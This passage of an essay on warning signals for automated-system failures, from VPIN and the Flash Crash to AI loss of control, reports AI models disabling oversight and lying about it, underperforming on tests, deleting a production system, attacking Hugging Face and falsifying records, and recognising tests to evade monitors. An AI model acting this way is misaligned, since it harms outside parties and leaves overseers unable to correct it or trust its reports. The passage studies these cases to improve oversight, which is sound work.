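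They also advise deciding in advance how to respond to a warning, because people tend to explain away warnings that conflict with their other goals. This kind of checking works well for assumptions that somebody has written down, but it cannot reveal a danger that nobody has imagined.

### VPIN and the Flash Crash

Economists have tried to find a more general warning in market data. The best-known attempt is VPIN ("volume-synchronised probability of informed trading"), which measures how one-sided trading has become. Market makers can make money when buyers and sellers arrive in similar numbers. If nearly everyone is selling, the sellers may know something the market makers do not, and the market makers keep buying shares that then lose value. If they lose too much this way, they may withdraw, and prices can then collapse.

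To calculate VPIN, an analyst divides trading into buckets of equal volume and estimates how much of each bucket consisted of purchases that buyers initiated and how much of sales that sellers initiated. For n buckets of volume V,

VPIN = (sum of |buy volume − sell volume| over the n buckets) ÷ (n × V).

Suppose each bucket holds 1,000 contracts, and the differences between buying and selling in the last five buckets are 200, 400, 600, 800 and 500. They add up to 2,500, and the total volume is 5,000, so VPIN is 0.5. When the next bucket fills, the oldest figure drops out. If the new difference is 900, VPIN rises to 3,200 ÷ 5,000 = 0.64. A bucket may take several minutes to fill in a quiet market and a few seconds in a busy one, so the measure updates more often when trading speeds up.

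*The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"* (Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, 2011) reported that VPIN, a measure of the imbalance between buying and selling, had been rising for E-mini futures for hours before the crash of 6 May 2010. By their calculation, it reached the highest level in the contract's history by 2:30 p.m., about 15 minutes before the worst of the fall. If they were right, regulators could have had time to act.

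Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed this in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014). They found that the measure reached its record high after the crash, not before it. They also found that it predicted volatility poorly and that any success it had came mainly from its mechanical connection with trading volume.

Much of the dispute concerns how to tell buying from selling. In the 2012 version of their method, Easley and his colleagues estimated the proportion of buying from how far the price moved over a short interval, rather than classifying each trade separately. If the price rises by one standard deviation, a typical-sized move for that interval, the formula counts about 84% of the volume as buying. In a bucket of 1,000 contracts, this gives a difference of about 680 between buying and selling. If the price does not move, the formula counts half the volume as buying, so the difference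 is zero even if buyers initiated every trade. Large price movements therefore raise VPIN automatically. When Andersen and Bondarenko used more accurate records of who initiated each trade, VPIN behaved in the opposite way.

Easley and his colleagues replied that their critics had not calculated VPIN by the original definition, and that it was meant to detect trading that harms market makers, not to forecast volatility in general. They worked with intervals because a trader can buy by waiting for sellers, and a record of who initiated each trade will then count the purchase as a sale. Andersen and Bondarenko answered that once they allowed for current volume and volatility, VPIN added nothing to forecasts of later volatility.

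The critics have the stronger case on the practical question. A warning measure should give supervisors information they can't already get from prices and volume, and its record on the most famous day should not depend so heavily on how an analyst sorts the trades. The idea behind VPIN may still be sound, since one-sided trading does hurt market makers.

Later evidence suggests that timing is a problem too. *Are high frequency traders responsible for extreme price movements?* used Nasdaq data that identify the direction of each trade, which removed the need to estimate it. VPIN rose rapidly before sudden price jumps but peaked only after them, so a supervisor who waited for an extreme reading might act too late. Responding to every rapid rise instead would require knowing how often such rises are not followed by a jump. The paper also found that high-frequency traders reduced their trading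 before the jumps, and it suggests watching for a rise in VPIN together with a fall in their share of trading.

### Slower recovery as a warning

Another possible warning, drawn from ecology and climate science, is slower recovery from small disturbances. Scientists call this critical slowing down, and it may occur when a system is close to a tipping point. Suppose a disturbance normally shrinks by half each minute, so that about 3% is left after five minutes. If the system weakens until a disturbance shrinks by only 10% each minute, about 59% is left after five minutes. Disturbances then pile up, so successive measurements become more alike and the swings become larger. Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2009) set out the idea in *Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions*.

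The theory of critical slowing down has a mixed record in finance. Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues (2016) studied major American share indices and found that prices became more variable before crashes but did not recover more slowly. Cees Diks, Cars Hommes and Juanxi Wang (2019) found evidence of slowing before the crash of October 1987, but less consistent results for later crises. The theory applies only when a system gradually approaches a tipping point. It would not have given warning of Citigroup's mistyped order, because the market was not close to a tipping point until the order arrived.

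### False alarms and hindsight

Even if a signal goes off before every crash, most of its alarms can be false because crashes are rare. Suppose a market has 2 crashes in 10,000 trading hours, and a signal goes off before both of them and in 1% of the other 9,998 hours. It would give 2 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. At about 1,640 trading hours a year, supervisors would get a false alarm roughly every three weeks and a correct one roughly every three years. For half of the alarms to be correct, the signal could go off in only 2 of the 9,998 ordinary hours.

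Under the rule for stopping a suspect system, supervisors should act on a 2% chance if the harm they would prevent is more than about 50 times the cost of acting. Halting the whole market every three weeks might not meet that condition, but asking someone to look at the order book for ten minutes easily would, provided that this person could do something useful in the time left. But after dozens of false alarms, staff may stop checking, as Citigroup's staff did with their many alerts about large orders.

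Researchers can also make a signal look better than it is by choosing it after the event. A worthless signal that goes off at random in 1% of hours has a 1 in 10,000 chance of catching two particular crashes. If a researcher tries 16,000 such signals, one or two will probably catch both by luck. Kesheng Wu and colleagues tried that many ways of calculating VPIN on about 100 futures contracts in *A Big Data Approach to Analyzing Market Volatility* (2013). These were variants of one measure and so far less independent than the random signals above, but choosing the best of them still exaggerates how well the measure works.

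Wu and colleagues reported a false-alarm rate of about 7% with well-chosen settings, but they counted an alarm as correct if volatility was above average afterwards. Above-average volatility is common and crashes are rare, so the figure does not show that VPIN can predict crashes, even though it is much better than being wrong 98% of the time. A convincing test would fix the formula and the alarm level in advance, then count every alarm over the following years, including those not followed by a crash.

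The same caution applies to non-statistical warnings. To judge whether Knight's staff should have acted on the 97 e-mails, an investigator would need to know how many similar messages arrived on ordinary mornings.

### Choosing a method

STPA is the most promising of these methods for finding controls missing from a design, because analysts look for commands that nothing checks and for information that never reaches the person or program that needs it. FMEA is still worth using alongside it for components that may break. Neither method will reveal that a safeguard has decayed since the analysis, so somebody has to keep checking the assumptions behind the analysis.

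A design may look complete even though people are too slow to use it. Only a timed drill can show this, preferably one in which staff are not told the fault. Drills are less useful for dangers that arise between firms, because one firm cannot rehearse its rivals' reactions. Regulators or exchanges would have to run a joint simulation, and they could also map the whole market's control structure to look for the missing controller. VPIN and similar measures might be a reason to pay more attention on a particular day, but the evidence does not justify relying on them to stop a market automatically.

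None of these methods directly tests whether people are willing to stop a system. The best evidence is a record of the times they have stopped it, including for false alarms. In 2017, for example, Tyler Capital stayed out of the market for twelve hours over what turned out to be a false alarm, as its program was working normally throughout. If a firm has run a complicated system for ten years and never stopped it unnecessarily, its staff may have excellent judgement, or they may be waiting for more certainty than a real emergency would allow.

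## What these cases show about losing control of AI

Writers on AI usually reserve the phrase "loss of control" for something far worse than Knight Capital's 45-minute trading accident. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use it for scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They judged in February 2026 that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for such a scenario. A trading accident can still be a useful precedent if the weaknesses in human oversight behind it would also matter with a more capable system.

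### How AI researchers define it

Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which a system undermines the people overseeing it, from passive loss, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose control. They mainly analyse the active kind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control to include both.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) thought such definitions too vague for governments to act on. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI, and could estimate the cost of 12. They graded events by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They call an event that costs less than about $1.4 billion a "Deviation" and do not count it as loss of control. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage that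 people can eventually contain, and "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as human extinction would be.

None of the cases without AI meets either definition literally. The table sets that requirement aside.

| Case | Outside anyone's control, and extremely costly or impossible to regain? (Bengio and colleagues) | Grade by cost (Stix and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | No. The firm stopped its router after 45 minutes. | Deviation, at about $460 million |
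| Flash Crash | No. Most prices recovered within minutes. | Deviation if only lasting losses count; Bounded if the brief fall of almost $1 trillion does |
| Morris worm | Only in part. Nobody controlled it, but administrators cleared it within days. | Probably Deviation |
| Tornado Cash | The closest case. Ethereum's users would have to agree to disable the pools. | Unclear, because it depends how much of the laundering counts as harm the pools caused |
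| Robodebt | No. Ministers could have stopped it on any working day. | Just below the threshold, as A$1.73 billion was then roughly US$1.2 billion to US$1.3 billion |

The Flash Crash is hard to grade because Stix and colleagues use one estimate of economic cost for both severity and persistence, so their scale has no place for an enormous loss that lasts a few minutes. They acknowledge that cost is an imperfect measure. Their threshold comes from a US government assessment of which events matter nationally, and it does not measure whether anybody could have intervened. If the firm's money had lasted, Knight's router would have passed $1.4 billion in losses after about two and a quarter hours at its average rate, but the fault and the missing safeguards would have been the same.

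Grading failures by cost helps a government decide which ones need a national response, but it is a poor way to find missing controls. Stix and colleagues note that some Deviations may be early warnings. One of their examples is a coding system that wiped a company's production database after users had told it to change nothing. If effective control means correcting a fault before it does harm, the users had lost control, regardless of the cost.

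How hard it is to regain control also matters, because people can prepare for a difficult recovery if they expect one. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its plans for responding to AI emergencies on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". Ethereum's users managed to reverse the theft from The DAO, although doing so split their ledger in two.

### Causes that need no intelligence

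The older cases are relevant to AI because their causes did not depend on a clever machine. Knight's router acted faster than its staff could respond. In the Flash Crash, programs that mostly followed their rules made one another's effects worse. Firms find it harder to stop a system they depend on, and Australian ministers left Robodebt running although they had the authority to end it. An AI system can also be fast, interact with other systems and become indispensable, even if it has no goals of its own.

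Barrett and colleagues apply the same reasoning in their version of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for AI. They point out that every AI system in an organisation might operate exactly as trained and still create a hazard. An AI system can also appear in the diagram both as a controller, when it decides what happens to something else, and as a controlled process, when people train, monitor and correct it. An analyst has to examine both loops, because a supervisor may watch an AI agent closely while nobody checks what the agent is doing to the business. Barrett and colleagues supply prompts for each part of a loop and demonstrate them on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

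The study covers one simple kind of control loop. It leaves out groups of AI agents, systems that change their own training, and systems with no single controller, so it fits an accident like Knight's better than one like the Flash Crash.

People also seem to become dependent on AI, as they did on older automated systems. Bengio and colleagues review evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount signs that it is wrong. People have shown this bias with older automation in aviation as well as with AI. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Another study found that clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after three months of working with AI support. A hospital in that position still has its staff, but they are a less reliable alternative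 to the machine than before.

Bollinger and colleagues think that gradual drift inside institutions deserves more attention now than an AI system's escape, because drift can happen with the abilities AI already has. They interviewed 14 specialists in security, intelligence and AI safety, and found that as agents prove useful, operators review the results less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and hand over decisions they never meant to. Detecting this drift would require watching the operators as well as the agent. Their example of a failure after deployment is an Amazon Web Services coding agent that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025. It deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Two months earlier, the programs that manage Amazon's address records, which used no learned model, had caused an outage of similar length.

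Trading programs that learn are a middle case. In the speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024), a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, imagined deep neural networks that choose and carry out their own trades. If one design outperformed human traders, investors would move money to it and rival firms would copy it. The market might then be efficient in calm periods but fragile in a shock, because so many programs would respond alike. Hall also feared that a program rewarded for profit could learn to profit by amplifying a shock. Reading the code would not reveal this behaviour, because nobody would have written it as a rule. Hall was describing a possible future, and understood that firms at the time were using deep learning to find trading signals but putting those signals into more predictable programs.

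### Gradual disempowerment

Passive loss of control could extend well beyond one firm. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to participate, for example as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI becomes cheaper or better than people in most of these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve human interests, even if no AI system disobeys an order.

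A government that raises most of its revenue from taxes on wages has a strong reason to keep its citizens employed and reasonably content. If taxes on AI companies replace most of that revenue, that reason weakens, even though everyone can still vote. Chin and colleagues describe the feared result as people being "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people have lost, limiting AI's influence, and strengthening people's influence.

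Robodebt is a small example of the first step towards losing control. Automation removed many of the officials who might have objected, but a recipient's lawsuit still ended the scheme. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a society in which courts, voters and workers can no longer stop such a scheme either. The older cases make the first step plausible, but they cannot show that the rest would follow, because businesses and governments still needed people in all of them.

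### What a trading program does not do

Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for active loss of control: an AI system is able to undermine human control, it tends to use that ability, and people deploy it where it has the access to do harm. Knight's router met only the third, because it was connected to the market and had permission to send orders. It contained no model of its supervisors and did nothing to counter their attempts to stop it.

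Safeguards that stop most random faults can fail against a system that searches for gaps. Suppose a company has blocked 99 of the 100 ways a program could do something forbidden. If a random fault is equally likely to take any of the 100, it gets through 1% of the time. A system that tries one way after another will get through within 100 attempts, and 100 copies that share what they learn may need only one attempt each. In Ashby's terms, the disturbances now depend on the controller's responses.

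Some AI models have evaded human oversight in experiments. Bengio and colleagues report that models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it. Other models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. A firm could get satisfactory answers to every question about its router without learning anything about this kind of behaviour.

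The market accidents were also mostly brief. Prices recovered after the Flash Crash because buyers still had money and wanted shares, and exchanges could cancel the worst trades. If AI systems came to run much of finance, government and communications, fewer independent people and institutions would be left to repair a failure.

These are good reasons not to use market accidents to estimate how bad a loss of control over AI could be, but the accidents are still relevant to how people lose control. The older cases also include concealment by people. Navinder Sarao placed false orders, and Australian officials misled the ombudsman about Robodebt. Records and independent checks eventually exposed both, and they are also useful when a machine's own reports are unreliable.

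### The incidents of 2026

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues could point mainly to rudimentary laboratory examples of losing control of AI. In July, AI agents at OpenAI attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could exploit flaws in software, and it meant to keep each agent isolated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 took part in the attack.

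OpenAI had unintentionally given many of these agents impossible tasks. The agents looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, and METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. Agents joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done, and succeeded in parts of about 7% of the records METR evaluated, always on a small scale.

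Much of this resembles the accidents without AI. OpenAI owned the computers and could have ended the test at any time, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was not aware of the attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI realising that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Even an instant off switch would have been too late, because almost all of the time taken to stop the attack was spent detecting it.

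*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites a scientific panel set up by the United Nations, which found that engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Knight's staff had likewise received messages about the fault in their system but did not recognise them as a warning.

Other features have no parallel in a trading program. OpenAI erased the message board when it rebuilt the service behind it, but within days of the tests restarting, the agents had made another. Knight could have ended its problem by removing the faulty code from all eight servers, because the router could not have written the code again. One agent at OpenAI also gave hundreds of assignments to other agents, whereas nothing coordinated the programs in the Flash Crash.

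The attack wound down after many agents' runs ended on 12 July. METR does not know why so many ended together, so this is not evidence that anybody stopped them. It does suggest that the agents could not or did not keep themselves running. Because OpenAI later regained control, the episode does not meet Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control, but it clearly involved a loss of effective control over the harm to Hugging Face. METR's account is limited because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the records, and missed a small part of the activity.

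Anthropic's incidents were less elaborate. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it eventually found four cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic concluded that the models had kept to the exercises they were given, and in some cases had tried to stop. Each incident involved a single copy of Claude, which did not try to hide the evidence. However, when researchers altered one record to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, the model still took offensive actions.

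Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a further search of recent internal tests of unreleased models. In tests run inside its own enclosure software, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden systems. It did find that models had exploited faulty settings in some enclosures, though without compromising any outside system. These findings suggest that a model can cause trouble without planning to escape human control, simply by persisting with its task and using whatever opening it finds.

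Monitoring such systems may also be getting harder. *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute, divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. It draws on 25 interviews with experts from AI developers, government, non-profit groups and universities to assess how oversight is likely to change as AI improves. Bengio and colleagues write that models now regularly recognise when a question is part of a test, and that penalising a model for evading oversight can lead it to produce answers that get past the monitor instead of doing what its developers intended.

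The evidence from 2026 supports both sides of the argument. Late detection and unplanned interaction were again enough for people to lose effective control, as the analogy predicts. But the agents also adapted to restrictions and altered records. An inspector who had studied only trading accidents would not have looked for either.

### Which questions carry over

Before a failure, the owner of an AI system can ask some of the same questions as the owner of any other automated system: who has the authority to stop it, how long stopping takes, and what would be lost by stopping it. Somebody still needs the power to end a run without asking permission, and must be able to do so before the harm becomes unacceptable.

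The question about warning signals needs a stricter answer for AI agents, because an agent might adjust its own reports to satisfy a supervisor. A router's count of its own trades may be wrong, but not for that reason. At least one signal about an agent should come from equipment that the agent cannot change, such as a separate record of network traffic. The records that investigators use afterwards should also come from such equipment. Exchanges keep their own record of every order, which is partly why regulators could reconstruct Knight's trading that morning in such detail.

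Drills and tests also become weaker evidence when an AI model can recognise them. A fixed program that misbehaves in 1% of runs, tested or not, has about a 13% chance of getting through 200 tests without misbehaving. Suppose an AI model also misbehaves in 1% of ordinary runs, but recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Its chance of getting through 200 tests without misbehaving is about 82%. An owner therefore needs to ask how often the model can tell a test from real use, and to compare its behaviour in tests with what it does afterwards.

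An owner who asks what happens when many copies act at once should also ask whether the copies can communicate. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated, but they shared a service for installing software.

The owner of an AI agent should also ask some new questions. Can the agent reach its off switch, its monitor or the settings that limit it? Could it leave behind instructions or copies that would keep running after a shutdown? Has it ever found a way around a restriction? The owner should also ask how the supervisors have changed, for example by comparing how often they rejected the agent's work in its first month with how often they reject it now. If the rate has fallen from 10% to 1%, the agent may have improved or the supervisors may have stopped checking. The owner can find out by adding known errors to the work and counting how many the supervisors catch.

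### Who can intervene, and in what time

Proposals for keeping control of AI work on very different timescales, and the fastest act before a person could. Anthropic has built an automatic monitor that detects when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape a testing environment, or unexpectedly gains internet access. The monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Like a trading firm's hard block, it responds to dangers its designers foresaw without waiting for a person, but its effectiveness depends on how well it recognises them.

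Stix and colleagues would limit in advance what a system can access and what it is allowed to do. An agent that only needs to read a database should not be able to delete it. This precaution does not require anyone to predict the model's abilities or intentions, which researchers still disagree about. But permissions make an agent useful, so a company under competitive pressure will be tempted to grant more.

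Rosenbacke and colleagues focus on the people who would have to intervene. They ask who inside an organisation can say no, who outside can check the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. They accept an answer only if it includes a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. They call an untested power to stop "a claim, not a fact". They think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge, because those changes happen before anyone has to stop anything.

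Naming a responsible person is not enough by itself. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate about the firm's controls less than five months before its accident, and this did not prevent it. An observed test of the router's off switch would have been more useful, especially if staff had not known what fault to expect. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that their proposals cannot make up for a system that is technically impossible to stop.

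They also want AI developers to publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it. Suppose a company produces a new version every two months, and its only team of checkers needs three months for each. After a year it has built six versions and checked four. The backlog grows by two versions every year unless the company builds more slowly, checks faster or releases systems that nobody has finished checking. Trading halts deal with a similar mismatch by stopping the market long enough for people to catch up. An exchange can halt all its members at once, but no authority can yet do that to every AI developer.

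In *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Gardels quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that people reach a critical point when the time left before they lose control is shorter than the time they need to learn how to keep it. This is the stopping-time rule applied to the whole field of AI, on a scale of years. Russell reports that most of the people he talks to think that point has passed. Their view is informed opinion rather than measurement, because nobody has a reliable estimate of either time.
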